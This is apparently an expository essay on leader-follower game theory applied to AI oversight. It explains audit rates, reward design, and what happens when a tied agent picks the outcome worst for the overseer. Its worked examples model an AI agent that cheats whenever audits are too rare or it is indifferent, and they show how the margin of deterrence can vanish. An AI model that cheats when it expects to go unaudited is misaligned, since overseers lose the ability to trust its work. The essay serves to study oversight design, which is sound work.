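# Favourable and unfavourable tie-breaking in the design of incentives for AI oversight

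## Overseers, agents and ties

A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, models two parties with different interests. The leader commits to a course of action, taking into account how the follower will respond. The follower observes this commitment and then does whatever is best by its own payoffs. Economists devised the model for competing firms, and researchers have since applied it to road tolls, electricity markets and airport patrols. It also describes much of the oversight of AI systems, in which a developer or operator decides in advance how often to check a system's work, what to reward and what to penalize, and the system then acts under those rules.

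The overseer is the party that moves first, and the agent is the party that responds. The literature also calls them leader and follower, or principal and agent. The design is whatever the overseer fixes in advance, such as an audit probability, a reward rule or a contract. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. Assigning payoffs to an AI system does not imply that it has wishes. Salas (2024) points out in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* that the whole problem can be read as the leader's alone, with the follower's payoffs serving as the leader's model of how the follower will react. On that reading, the quality of the overseer's design depends on how accurately the agent's payoffs predict its behaviour.

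The overseer may commit to a definite action or to a probability of taking it. In the second case, the agent knows the probability but not the result of the draw. For example, it knows that one task in ten is audited, but not whether the current task is one of them. Most of what follows depends on randomized designs like this.

### From Stackelberg's duopoly to the two assumptions

Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 for two firms that make the same good. In Salas's version, each unit costs $c$ to make and the price falls with total output $q$ as $p_0 - \alpha q$. If the firms choose their outputs simultaneously, each earns $(p_0-c)^2/9\alpha$. If one firm commits first and the other reacts, the leader earns $(p_0-c)^2/8\alpha$ and the follower earns $(p_0-c)^2/16\alpha$. The leader earns more because it can work out the follower's reaction in advance. That reaction is unambiguous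 here because the follower has exactly one best output for each output the leader might choose.

In many other problems the follower has several equally good replies. Write $x$ for the design, $y$ for the agent's action, and $u_O(x,y)$ and $u_A(x,y)$ for the payoffs of overseer and agent. The best-response set contains every action that gives the agent its highest payoff under the design:

$$BR(x) = \arg\max_{y} u_A(x,y).$$

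A tie occurs when the agent's best-response set contains more than one action. The agent is indifferent among those actions, but the overseer usually is not, so assuming that the agent does what is best for it does not determine the overseer's outcome. Salas gives a small case in which the leader picks a number $x$ to minimize $|x| + y$, while the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xy$. At $x = 0$ every $y$ is equally good for the follower, so the leader's result could be anything from 0 to 1. Salas calls such a problem ill-posed, and it can't be solved without an extra rule about ties.

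The optimistic assumption is that a tied agent picks the action that is best for the overseer. The overseer's problem becomes

$$\max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_O(x,y).$$

Under the pessimistic assumption a tied agent picks the action that is worst for the overseer, and the problem is

$$\sup_{x}\ \min_{y \in BR(x)} u_O(x,y).$$

The pessimistic formula uses "sup" instead of "max" because a maximum must be reached by some design, and under the pessimistic assumption there may be no such design. The supremum is the level that payoffs can approach as closely as one likes, whether or not any design reaches it. The agent takes a best response in both formulas, and the only other difference is the assumption about which option it chooses when several are equally good for it.

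*On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (Leitmann, 1978) extended Stackelberg's idea to followers who may have more than one rational response. It defined a strategy that guarantees an upper limit on the leader's loss, whichever of those responses the follower chooses.

 

Başar, Bensoussan and Sethi (2010), in *Differential games with mixed leadership*, describe the same idea in terms of finding the best policy when the follower chooses the rational replies that are worst for the leader. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, credit Leitmann with both forms and trace the names "strong" for the favourable choice and "weak" for the unfavourable one to Breton and colleagues.

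The words "optimistic" and "pessimistic" come from bilevel optimization, the branch of mathematics that grew out of Stackelberg's model. A bilevel problem is an optimization problem in which one constraint is that another party has solved its own optimization problem. The two vocabularies are now used together. For example, Wang (2026) uses "strong/optimistic" and "weak/pessimistic" as single labels in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*.

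### An audit worked through

Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 16*, gives an inspection game that shows how much can depend on how a tie is broken. In an oversight version of the game, an overseer can audit a piece of work or leave it alone, and an agent can comply with its instructions or cheat. In each cell the overseer's payoff comes first.

| | Agent complies | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
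| Audit | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |

The overseer loses 1 by auditing an agent that has complied. Its payoff is −6 when an audit catches cheating and −10 when cheating goes undetected, so the overseer would much rather deter cheating than catch it. The agent gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 9 if caught.

Let the overseer commit to auditing with probability $x$. Complying gives the agent 0 whatever $x$ is. Cheating gives it

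$$(1-x)\cdot 1 + x\cdot(-9) = 1 - 10x,$$

which is positive below $x = 1/10$, negative above it and exactly zero at $1/10$. The agent therefore cheats if the audit rate is under one in ten and complies if the rate is over one in ten. At one in ten it is indifferent.

The overseer's expected payoff is $-x$ if the agent complies, since it pays only for the audits. If the agent cheats, the payoff is $-10(1-x) - 6x = -10 + 4x$. Some audit rates on either side of the tie give these results:

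| Audit rate | Agent's payoff from cheating | Agent's best response | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | cheat | −10 |
| 9.9% | 0.01 | cheat | −9.604 |
| 10% | 0 | either | −0.1 or −9.6 |
| 10.1% | −0.01 | comply | −0.101 |
| 11% | −0.1 | comply | −0.11 |
| 100% | −9 | comply | −1 |

Under the optimistic assumption that a tied agent doesn't cheat, the best design is an audit rate of exactly 10 percent, which gives the overseer an expected payoff of −0.1. At that rate the agent does equally well by cheating, and if it cheats, the overseer's expected payoff falls to −9.6, nearly as bad as with no oversight at all.

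In this game, the overseer can break the tie by auditing slightly more often. At an audit rate of 10.1 percent, the agent strictly prefers to comply, and the overseer spends only a thousandth of a unit more on auditing than it would at the tie. More generally, let the margin $\delta$ be the amount by which the agent prefers complying. To secure a margin of $\delta$, the overseer must audit at the rate $(1+\delta)/10$, so each unit of margin requires it to spend another tenth of a unit.

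If the overseer cannot commit to an audit rate and both parties choose at the same time, Kroer finds a single equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone). The overseer audits with probability 1/10, the agent cheats with probability 1/5, and the overseer's expected payoff is −2. The optimistic overseer commits to the same audit rate but gets −0.1, and all of the improvement comes from the indifferent agent, which never cheats in that model. Commitment helps even if the agent does not break the tie in the overseer's favour, because the overseer can instead commit to auditing 10.1 percent of the time and get −0.101. But the usual statement of the benefit, with exactly 10 percent and −0.1, assumes a favourable tie-break.

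### Why optimized designs end in ties

In the audit game, an exact tie results directly from the overseer's optimizing, not from a coincidence of round numbers. Over the whole range of audit rates at which the agent complies, further audits use resources without benefiting the overseer. The overseer therefore lowers the rate until the agent is only just willing to comply, which is the point where complying and not complying are tied. The same happens with a reward that the overseer pays for compliance, because the overseer could keep any amount above what the agent needs.

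If an overseer had to audit either always or never, it would always audit, at a cost of 1, and its agent would prefer complying by a margin of 9. Randomizing cuts that cost by nine tenths but reduces the margin to zero.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that this pattern holds very widely. They consider games in which both parties have finitely many actions and the overseer may randomize over its own. For any agent payoffs, if the overseer's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best design under the optimistic assumption is unique. That design is either pure (a single action) or randomized and "unstable", which means that the agent has another best response that leaves the overseer strictly worse off. If the agent's payoffs are random too, the pure designs are all free of ties.

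The proof is geometric. For each action of the agent, the designs under which that action is a best response form a region with flat sides and corners. In the audit game the designs form a line from 0 to 1; cheating is a best response from 0 to 1/10, and complying from 1/10 to 1. As long as the agent's action stays the same, the overseer's expected payoff is linear in the design, so within each region it reaches its highest value at a corner. Only the corners therefore need checking. The audit game has four, shown here with the overseer's payoffs: no audits with cheating (−10), one in ten with cheating (−9.6), one in ten with compliance (−0.1), and constant audits with compliance (−1).

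Suppose the best corner is a randomized design. The overseer can then shift its probabilities slightly in some direction and also in the opposite direction. If the agent had only one best response at that design, neither small shift would change that response, so the design would lie between two others in the same region, which is impossible for a corner. The agent must therefore be tied between at least two best responses. The tie is harmless only if those responses give the overseer exactly equal payoffs, which has probability zero when the overseer's payoffs come from a continuous distribution.

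Bulinski and colleagues also bound the probability that the tie is nearly harmless. The gap is the overseer's loss when the tied agent switches to the unfavourable response, which is 9.5 in the audit game. If the overseer's payoffs are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the best design is randomized and has a gap of at most $\Delta$ is at most a constant times $\Delta/W$, where the constant depends on the number of actions. A trivial gap is therefore rare where the overseer gains by randomizing, but harmful ties need not be likely in any given game, since the best design may well be pure.

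The payoffs in a real oversight problem are not random, and their structure can make a tie harmless. In a zero-sum game, one party's gain is the other's loss, so when the agent is indifferent between two actions, the overseer is too. The audit game is far from zero-sum. Overseer and agent both do better when the agent complies unaudited than when an audit catches it cheating, and the damage from cheating is many times the agent's gain. The agent can therefore be indifferent to a choice that matters greatly to the overseer.

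Security games, in which a defender spreads scarce patrols over several targets and an attacker picks one, produce ties in another way. If one target is the most attractive to the attacker, the defender can usually do better by moving protection there from targets the attacker would ignore, until other targets become equally attractive. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, therefore call ties "not rare corner cases" but a recurring situation. They note that algorithms that avoid giving any target too much or too little protection mostly return tied solutions. In one of their examples, a defender has a single patrol for four targets and may divide its time freely. The best division covers three targets with probability 4/15 each and the fourth with probability 1/5, which leaves the attacker indifferent among all four.

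Kiekintveld and colleagues adopt the optimistic assumption for their algorithms partly because it ensures that an optimal design always exists, and partly because most of the related literature already used it. They add that the leader can often, though not always, bring about the favourable outcome by moving slightly away from the tie, as the overseer does at 10.1 percent.

Raising the audit rate from 10 to 10.1 percent secures compliance, but 10.05 percent would do so with less auditing, and 10.01 percent with less still. A cautious overseer can always lower the rate a little further while staying above 10 percent, so no rate is best. This leaves open how much the lack of a best rate matters and what the overseer should choose instead. The step to 10.1 percent also required little extra auditing only because the overseer could set any rate it liked. If its staff or schedules allow only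 certain combinations of checks, a small step of the right kind may not exist, and caution could then require much more checking.

The overseer may also be wrong about the agent's payoffs. Kroer lists three common objections to security-game models: they assume that the follower observes the leader's strategy perfectly, that the follower is perfectly rational, and that the leader knows the follower's payoffs exactly. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth 1.2 to the agent, but the overseer believes it is worth 1. The true tie is then at an audit rate of about 11.8 percent. If the overseer audits 11 percent of the work, one percentage point above the tie it calculated, the agent strictly prefers to cheat, and the overseer's expected payoff is −9.56. How wide a margin the overseer should leave depends on how wrong it may be about the agent.

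## Why a cautious overseer may have no best design

A cautious overseer has no best rate in the audit game because its payoff drops suddenly at the tie. Let $V_p(x)$ be the overseer's expected payoff at audit rate $x$ under the pessimistic assumption, on which a tied agent cheats. Then

$$V_p(x)=\begin{cases}-10+4x & \text{if } x\le 1/10,\\ -x & \text{if } x>1/10.\end{cases}$$

As the audit rate falls from 100 percent towards 10 percent, the overseer's payoff rises from −1 towards −0.1, but at exactly 10 percent it drops to −9.6. The supremum is therefore −0.1, and no audit rate reaches it. The optimistic assumption changes only the payoff at 10 percent, from −9.6 to −0.1, which makes 10 percent the best audit rate.

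A less cautious overseer has the same problem. Suppose it assumes that a tied agent cheats with probability $q$. The payoff at 10 percent is then $-0.1-9.5q$, which is below −0.1 unless $q$ is zero, so even a one-in-a-million chance of cheating at the tie leaves the overseer without a best rate. Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, discuss problems in which the leader assigns a probability to each tied response, and point out that these, like the pessimistic problem, may have no solution.

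Bulinski and colleagues show that a randomized best design under the optimistic assumption is almost always unique and has a harmful tie. Let $V$ be the optimistic payoff from such a design. The tie makes the pessimistic payoff there lower than $V$, and every other design has a payoff below $V$ even under the optimistic assumption. If a small adjustment makes the intended action the agent's only best response, a pessimistic overseer can get as close to $V$ as it likes but never reach it. So, as in the audit game, there is normally no best pessimistic design when the overseer gains by randomizing and can break the tie with a small adjustment.

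### The same drop with continuous choices

The drop also occurs when both parties choose from a continuous range, so it does not depend on the agent having only two actions and having to jump from one to the other.

Suppose that an overseer chooses how much weight $x$ to give to care in an agent's reward, and the agent chooses a level of care $y$, both between 0 and 1. The agent's payoff is $xy$. The weight costs the overseer $x$, and the agent's care saves it $y$, so its net cost is $x-y$, which it wants to make as small as possible. (Papers on bilevel optimization usually work with costs, and the infimum, the level that costs can approach from above, then takes the place of the supremum.)

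With any positive weight $x$, the agent does best by taking full care, and the overseer's cost is $x-1$. That is −0.5 at a weight of 0.5, −0.9 at 0.1 and −0.999 at 0.001. At a weight of zero, the agent earns nothing at any level of care, so every level is a best response. The pessimistic assumption picks $y=0$, so the cost jumps to 0, and no weight reaches the infimum of −1. The optimistic assumption picks full care instead, so the best design is a weight of zero, even though it gives the agent no reward for care.

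The payoffs in this example are simple polynomials, and both parties choose from a closed interval, so nothing about it is irregular. Lampariello, Sagratella and Stein (2018), in *The Standard Pessimistic Bilevel Problem*, use a similar example, in which the leader's cost is $x^2+y$, the follower minimizes $xy$, and both choose between −1 and 1. The leader's worst-case cost is $x^2-1$ for positive $x$ and $x^2+1$ otherwise, so it approaches −1 as $x$ falls to zero but equals 1 at zero. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single–level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, say it is very easy to find problems that have an optimistic solution but no pessimistic one, and list this among the main obstacles to solving pessimistic problems.

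### What happens to the best responses at a tie

Weierstrass's theorem is the usual way to prove that a best choice exists: a continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded one) reaches its maximum. The designs and actions above form compact sets, and the payoffs $u_O$ and $u_A$ are continuous. But the overseer's payoff also depends on which responses are best for the agent, and that set can change abruptly as the design changes.

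It can do so in one direction only. If a sequence of designs $x_n$ converges to $x$, and best responses $y_n$ to those designs converge to $y$, then $y$ is a best response to $x$:

$$x_n\to x,\quad y_n\in BR(x_n),\quad y_n\to y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y\in BR(x).$$

Under $x_n$, the response $y_n$ gives the agent at least as high a payoff as any alternative $z$, so $u_A(x_n,y_n)\ge u_A(x_n,z)$. Both sides are continuous, so the inequality still holds in the limit, and a limit of best responses is therefore a best response. With compact action sets, this property amounts to upper semicontinuity of the best-response map. It still allows other responses to become best at the limit.

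Lower semicontinuity rules out such newcomers. It requires that every best response at $x$ be the limit of best responses at nearby designs:

$$x_n\to x,\quad y\in BR(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{there are } y_n\in BR(x_n)\text{ with } y_n\to y.$$

The audit game violates this condition when the rate is 10 percent, because cheating is a best response there but not at any higher rate. In the second example, every level of care below 1 is a best response at zero weight but not at any positive weight.

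Upper semicontinuity of the best-response correspondence is enough to give an optimistic overseer a best design. Take a sequence of designs whose payoffs approach the optimistic supremum, and pair each with its most favourable best response. By compactness, a subsequence of these pairs converges to a limit $(x^*,y^*)$. Upper semicontinuity makes $y^*$ a best response to $x^*$, and continuity makes the pair's payoff equal to the supremum. Since the optimistic overseer assumes that the agent breaks ties in the overseer's favour, $x^*$ is a best design.

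With the least favourable responses, the same argument again produces a pair whose payoff equals the supremum, but $y^*$ may not be the worst response at $x^*$, because the set of responses may gain worse ones at the limit. In the audit game, the limiting pair is a 10 percent rate with compliance, and the response gained is cheating. Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, find the same gap in problems with one leader and several followers. Some pair of decision and response attains the pessimistic value, and the decision solves the pessimistic problem if the response map is also lower semicontinuous at the limit. They give an example to show that this condition is necessary.

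Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, put the two existence theorems side by side. Both ask for smooth functions and a compact, non-empty set of feasible choices. The optimistic theorem adds a standard regularity condition on the constraints, while the pessimistic one adds lower semicontinuity of the map from designs to the worst tied responses, at every design. (Their labels can mislead, since they attach "weak" to the optimistic position and "strong" to the pessimistic one, the reverse of the usual convention.)

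### When a best design exists

If the agent has exactly one best response to every design, as in Stackelberg's duopoly, the overseer's payoff is both upper and lower semicontinuous, and therefore continuous. A best design then exists and is the same under both assumptions. A best design also exists whenever the overseer has finitely many designs to choose from, because a finite list of payoffs has a largest entry. For example, the overseer that must audit always or never does best to audit always, even under the pessimistic assumption.

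Lower semicontinuity can also hold where ties are everywhere, although Lampariello and colleagues consider it a strong requirement in general. Salas proves one useful case, which he traces to work by Lucchetti, Mignanego and Pieri in 1987. The agent's payoff must be linear in its action and must not depend on the design. The design must affect the agent only through linear limits on its actions, and the feasible combinations of design and action must form a compact set. Under these conditions, the best-response map is lower semicontinuous and a best pessimistic design exists.

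Stein and Zemkoho give a problem of this type. The leader chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$, neither of them negative, with a sum of at most 6. This leaves the follower a budget of $15-x_1-2x_2$ to divide between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The follower cares only about the total, so it spends the whole budget and is indifferent to how it divides it. The leader's cost is $-5x_1-8x_2-4y_1+y_2$, so it is far from indifferent. Substituting the best and worst divisions gives these costs for the two designs that matter:

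| Design $(x_1,x_2)$ | Budget left | Cost if the follower divides it favourably | Cost if it divides it unfavourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 9 | −66 | −21 |
| (0, 6) | 3 | −60 | −45 |

The optimistic solution, (6, 0), and the pessimistic solution, (0, 6), both exist, and both have ties. The follower's options change smoothly with the budget, so no new response appears suddenly. But the overseer, who is minimising, loses a lot by being cautious, since the best value it can guarantee is −45, compared with −66 when the follower is favourable. In the audit game, the overseer loses almost nothing by being cautious, yet there is no best cautious design. Whether an optimum exists therefore doesn't show how much the overseer loses through caution.

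Salas's theorem fits oversight that limits an agent's actions without changing the payoffs from those that remain, as a quota or a compute budget can. It does not cover audits and reward rules, because they work by changing the agent's payoffs.

Sometimes the overseer's aim takes the form of a constraint. It may want the lowest audit rate at which the agent does not cheat, whichever best response it picks. Wiesemann, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2013), in *Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, studied problems whose constraints must hold for every optimal response of the follower, and gave conditions that guarantee a solution. In symbols, the overseer's problem is

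$$\max_x\ f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for all } y\in BR(x).$$

The ordinary pessimistic problem is the special case in which the overseer adds a number $\tau$ to its design and maximises $\tau$ subject to $u_O(x,y)\ge\tau$ for every best response $y$.

Existence now depends on whether the permitted designs form a closed set, which means that a limit of permitted designs must itself be permitted. In the audit game the permitted rates are all those above 10 percent, and there is no lowest number above 10. (An optimistic version would ask only that some best response satisfy the constraint, which 10 percent does.)

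If the best-response map is lower semicontinuous and $g$ is continuous, the set of permitted designs is closed. Suppose that permitted designs $x_n$ converge to $x$, and let $y$ be any best response to $x$. By lower semicontinuity, there are best responses $y_n$ to the designs $x_n$ that converge to $y$. Each satisfies $g(x_n,y_n)\le 0$, so $g(x,y)\le 0$ by continuity. If, in addition, the overseer chooses from a compact set, $f$ is continuous, and at least one design is permitted, then a best design exists.

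### Designs that come close

When no best design exists, an overseer can choose one within some small amount $\eta$ of the supremum. Such a design always exists, by the definition of a supremum. In the audit game, any rate above 10 percent and up to $10+100\eta$ percent works.

Another remedy is to restrict the choice to a finite grid. If the overseer considers only whole percentages, the pessimistic payoff is −9.6 at 10 percent and −0.11 at 11 percent, and it falls by 0.01 with each further point. The best rate on the grid is therefore 11 percent, where the payoff is 0.01 below the supremum. With steps of a tenth of a percent, the best rate is 10.1 percent, where the payoff is 0.001 below it. The method works well when the overseer sets one number, but five audit rates in whole percentages already give about ten billion combinations. A grid can also miss a favourable region entirely if the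 region is narrower than the step.

Most of the mathematical literature instead enlarges the set of responses that the overseer guards against. For a small positive number $\varepsilon$, let $BR_\varepsilon(x)$ contain every action that gives the agent a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of its best. The overseer then prepares for the worst action in this larger set. Caruso and colleagues describe how Loridan and Morgan developed the method.

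If "within $\varepsilon$" includes a loss of exactly $\varepsilon$, cheating in the audit game stays in the set up to and including an audit rate of $(1+\varepsilon)/10$. The overseer's payoff then drops at that rate instead of at 10 percent, so there is still no best design. If the loss must be strictly smaller than $\varepsilon$, cheating leaves the set at exactly $(1+\varepsilon)/10$, and that rate is the best design. It is 10.1 percent when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Requiring the agent to prefer compliance by a margin of at least $\varepsilon$ leads to the same rate. Caruso and colleagues give an example with continuous actions in which the inclusive version fails in the same way, and they show that the strict version has a solution under fairly mild conditions.

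Convexity removes the need for this distinction. Lampariello and colleagues assume, among other things, that the agent chooses from a convex set and that its cost is a convex function of its action. If a response costs the agent exactly $\varepsilon$ more than a best response, moving it slightly towards a best response then brings the excess below $\varepsilon$. A strict inequality still holds after small changes in the design, so nearby designs have similar near-best responses. The enlarged map is therefore continuous, and the perturbed problem has a solution for every positive $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the optimal costs of the perturbed problems converge to the infimum of the original problem.

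The care example shows how fast. An agent that accepts a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ may choose any $y$ with $xy\ge x-\varepsilon$, so its care can fall to $1-\varepsilon/x$ when $x$ is at least $\varepsilon$. The overseer's worst-case cost is then

$$x-1+\frac{\varepsilon}{x},$$

which is lowest at $x=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where it equals $-1+2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Caruso and colleagues obtain the same expression in a variant where the design also limits the agent's options.

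| $\varepsilon$ | Best weight | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | −0.998 |

The overseer must divide $\varepsilon$ by four to halve the distance from −1. The method is useful in problems with many variables, where nobody knows in advance where the ties lie. It isn't needed in an example this simple, since a small positive weight obviously works.

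Wiesemann and colleagues developed convergent approximations for problems that need not be convex, provided that the design does not affect which actions the agent can take. Audits and rewards often meet this condition, but quotas and permissions do not. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (2019) extends the protection against near-best responses to problems where the design also restricts the agent's actions. Lampariello and colleagues do the same by another method.

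Another approach is to perturb the agent's payoffs. In *A regularization method for ill-posed bilevel optimization problems*, Bergounioux and Haddou (2018) shift the overseer's payoff so that it is always positive, then subtract a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of its square from the agent's payoff. The agent then slightly prefers whatever hurts the overseer, and all its remaining best responses are worth the same to the overseer. A best design exists for every positive $\varepsilon$. If the small term is added instead of subtracted, the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero is an optimistic solution.

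To show that their designs converge to a pessimistic solution, they assume that the slope of the agent's payoff is bounded away from zero near those designs. The care example breaks that assumption. With the overseer's payoff shifted to $y-x+2$, the best weight is about $6\varepsilon$. The slope of the agent's payoff equals this weight, so it goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the limiting design is the tie.

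### When the missing optimum does harm

An overseer that can accept a loss of a thousandth of a unit can audit 10.1 percent of the work, so it doesn't need an exact optimum to exist. An exact optimum can also be worth less than it seems. In an example from Caruso and colleagues, the leader's cost is $x-y+1$, with both choices between 0 and 1, and the follower is indifferent to $y$. The optimistic optimum exists and gives the leader a cost of 0. If the follower bears a cost of $y/n$, however large $n$ is, it chooses $y=0$ and the leader's cost is at least 1.

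The missing optimum causes trouble when software returns the design at which the agent is indifferent. Suppose an overseer uses a solver to find the lowest audit rate $x$ at which complying is at least as good for the agent as cheating. The constraint is $1-10x\le 0$, so the answer is exactly 10 percent. The solver reports an expected payoff of −0.1, which is correct as a supremum, but if the indifferent agent cheats, the overseer's expected payoff is −9.6. Solvers also accept small violations of a constraint, so the answer may come out as 9.99999 percent, at which the agent strictly prefers to cheat.

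Methods built for the pessimistic problem can lead to the same mistake in their last step. Lampariello and colleagues prove that their perturbed designs converge to a minimum of the "closure" of the worst-case cost, a function that takes the lower nearby value at each jump. In their example, the closure reaches its minimum of −1 at $x=0$, where the true worst-case cost is 1. The limit therefore gives the right value but a bad design. An overseer should use a design computed for some positive $\varepsilon$ and check it against the agent's worst best response before adopting it.

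A proof can also go wrong by assuming that a best design exists. Suppose an analysis of the audit game begins, "let $x^*$ be the cautious overseer's best audit rate". This rate can't be above 10 percent, because a slightly lower rate would be better. So it is at most 10 percent, where the payoff is never higher than −9.6, and it seems to follow that the cautious overseer can't expect more than −9.6. Yet auditing 10.1 percent of the work yields −0.101. The conclusion is wrong because $x^*$ doesn't exist, even though each step follows from the one before. Arguments from first-order conditions, which describe what must hold at an optimum, need similar care. Lampariello and colleagues leave them aside because the assumptions behind them fail in their setting.

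Automatic tuning has the same problem. A procedure that lowers the audit rate as long as the overseer's payoff improves can continue all the way to 10 percent, where the overseer loses 9.5 if the agent cheats. The overseer has to set a stopping point in advance by deciding what saving is too small to pursue.

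## The case for assuming a favourable choice

Most of the literature assumes that a tied agent does what the overseer prefers, even though much can go wrong if it doesn't. The simplest defence of this assumption is that the agent has some goodwill towards the overseer. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower could reasonably do the leader a favour, but drops the assumption for games with several followers. Since the agent's payoff is the same whether or not it does the favour, the goodwill has to come from something that the payoffs leave out.

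Two other arguments do not depend on goodwill. One derives the favourable choice from the definition of equilibrium. The other shows that the overseer can usually get almost the same payoff from a slightly different design, however the agent breaks the tie.

The favourable assumption and the argument for it both go back to early work on inspections. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966), Maschler studied an inspectee who has promised to perform a duty and an inspector who occasionally checks. The inspector may announce its inspection probabilities in advance, and the inspectee can't respond by threatening to break its word because it has already made the promise. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), Maschler postulated that an indifferent inspectee chooses the "Pareto-optimal" response, meaning the one that helps the inspector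 without making the inspectee worse off. He also noted that without this postulate the inspector could still get as close as it liked to the same payoff by inspecting slightly more often.

### Ties in equilibrium

An equilibrium of a leader-follower game consists of a design $x^*$ and a complete plan $r$ for the agent. The plan gives a response $r(x)$ to every design the overseer might announce, including the ones it never does. The equilibrium is subgame perfect if the agent's plan is optimal after every announcement and the overseer's design is optimal given the plan:

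$$r(x)\in BR(x)\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad u_O(x^*,r(x^*))\ \ge\ u_O(x,r(x))\ \text{ for every } x.$$

The condition on the agent allows any response at a tie. It is the condition on the overseer that rules out most of them.

Suppose the agent in the audit game plans to cheat with probability $q$ when the audit rate is exactly 10 percent. If $q$ is positive, the overseer has no best rate, as before, because it could do better than 10 percent by auditing slightly more, and better than any higher rate by auditing slightly less. No equilibrium can therefore include such a plan. If $q$ is zero, 10 percent is the best rate, and the result is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium.

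Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir made this argument in 1991. *Recursive Inspection Games* proves it for all games with two actions on each side in which the overseer wants to audit only a cheating agent, the agent wants to cheat only when there is no audit, and the overseer is better off if the agent complies at the tie.

The tie survives when audits make mistakes. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, let the inspector announce a statistical test that sometimes flags honest behaviour. The inspectee loses $b$ if the test catches a violation, gains $d$ if the test misses it, and loses $f$ from a false alarm. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a false alarm, and let $\beta(\alpha)$ be the lowest probability of missing a violation that a test with that false-alarm rate can guarantee. Violating then pays $-b+(b+d)\beta(\alpha)$, and behaving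 legally pays $-f\alpha$. Avenhaus and Okada's general result leaves open what the inspectee does when these are equal. Yet when the payoffs do not depend on timing, the best test makes them exactly equal,

$$-b+(b+d)\,\beta(\alpha)+f\alpha=0,$$

and in equilibrium the inspectee behaves legally.

Let $b=9$ and $d=1$, as in the audit game. Suppose a false alarm lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the test catches cheating with probability $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The equation becomes $1-10\sqrt{\alpha}+\alpha=0$, so the overseer flags about 1 percent of honest work and catches about 10.1 percent of cheating. The detection rate must be slightly above 10 percent because false alarms make honest work less attractive.

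An overseer with a limited number of audits may face a tie at every stage. Suppose it has one audit for two tasks. The agent will cheat at most once and can see whether the overseer has used the audit. If the agent cheats undetected, it gains 1 and the overseer loses 1. If the overseer detects the cheating, the agent loses 9 and the overseer loses 0.6. If the overseer uses its audit on the first task, an agent that has complied so far will cheat on the second. If the overseer saves the audit, the agent complies on the second.

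Let $p$ be the probability that the overseer audits the first task. The agent's expected payoff is $p$ if it complies on that task, because $p$ is its chance of cheating safely later, and $1-10p$ if it cheats. These payoffs are equal at $p=1/11$. At this audit rate, the overseer's expected loss is 0.09 if the tied agent complies on the first task and 0.96 if it cheats. *Recursive Inspection Games* solves the general problem, with any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. In its equilibrium, the inspectee behaves legally as long as any inspections remain, then violates in each remaining period until it has committed all its intended violations. The solution therefore relies on the favourable choice at the tie in every period in which the inspector still has a decision to make.

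### Why small steps matter to the argument

The ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, has a similar tie. One player proposes how to split \$10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its own money accepts any positive offer and is indifferent to an offer of zero. If the proposer can offer any fraction of a cent, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is an offer of zero that the responder accepts. If the responder would reject zero with positive probability, the proposer would do better with a tiny positive offer, but could always improve on that with a smaller one, so no offer would be best. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) points to this parallel in explaining why equilibrium often requires favourable choices at ties.

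The argument changes if money comes in whole dollars. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes two predictions. Either the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts because of a tie-breaking rule, or the proposer offers the smallest positive amount, \$1. A responder that rejects zero can now be part of an equilibrium, because \$1 is the proposer's best offer to it.

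The same happens in the audit game if the overseer can't adjust its rate as finely as it likes. Suppose 10 percent is one of the available rates. It remains the best choice as long as the tied agent cheats rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the next rate up:

| Next available rate | Overseer's payoff at that rate | Highest chance of cheating at the tie for which 10% is still best |
|---|---|---|
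| 10.1% | −0.101 | 0.01% |
| 11% | −0.11 | 0.1% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 1.1% |
| 100% | −1 | 9.5% |

If the tied agent cheats more often than this, the overseer moves up to the next rate, and that is also an equilibrium. So with a finite list of rates, an agent that always cheats at the tie is as consistent with equilibrium as one that never does. The overseer's loss is still limited, because its equilibrium payoff lies between the payoff at the next rate and −0.1, a narrow range if the steps between rates are small.

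### Consistency and prediction

Even if the overseer can adjust the audit rate in arbitrarily small steps, the agent has no reason to comply under the equilibrium argument. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the agent earns 0 whether it complies or cheats. If the overseer expects cheating and raises the rate to 10.1 percent, the agent complies and again earns 0. The proof uses the threat of this small increase to rule out cheating, but the increase would not reduce the agent's payoff.

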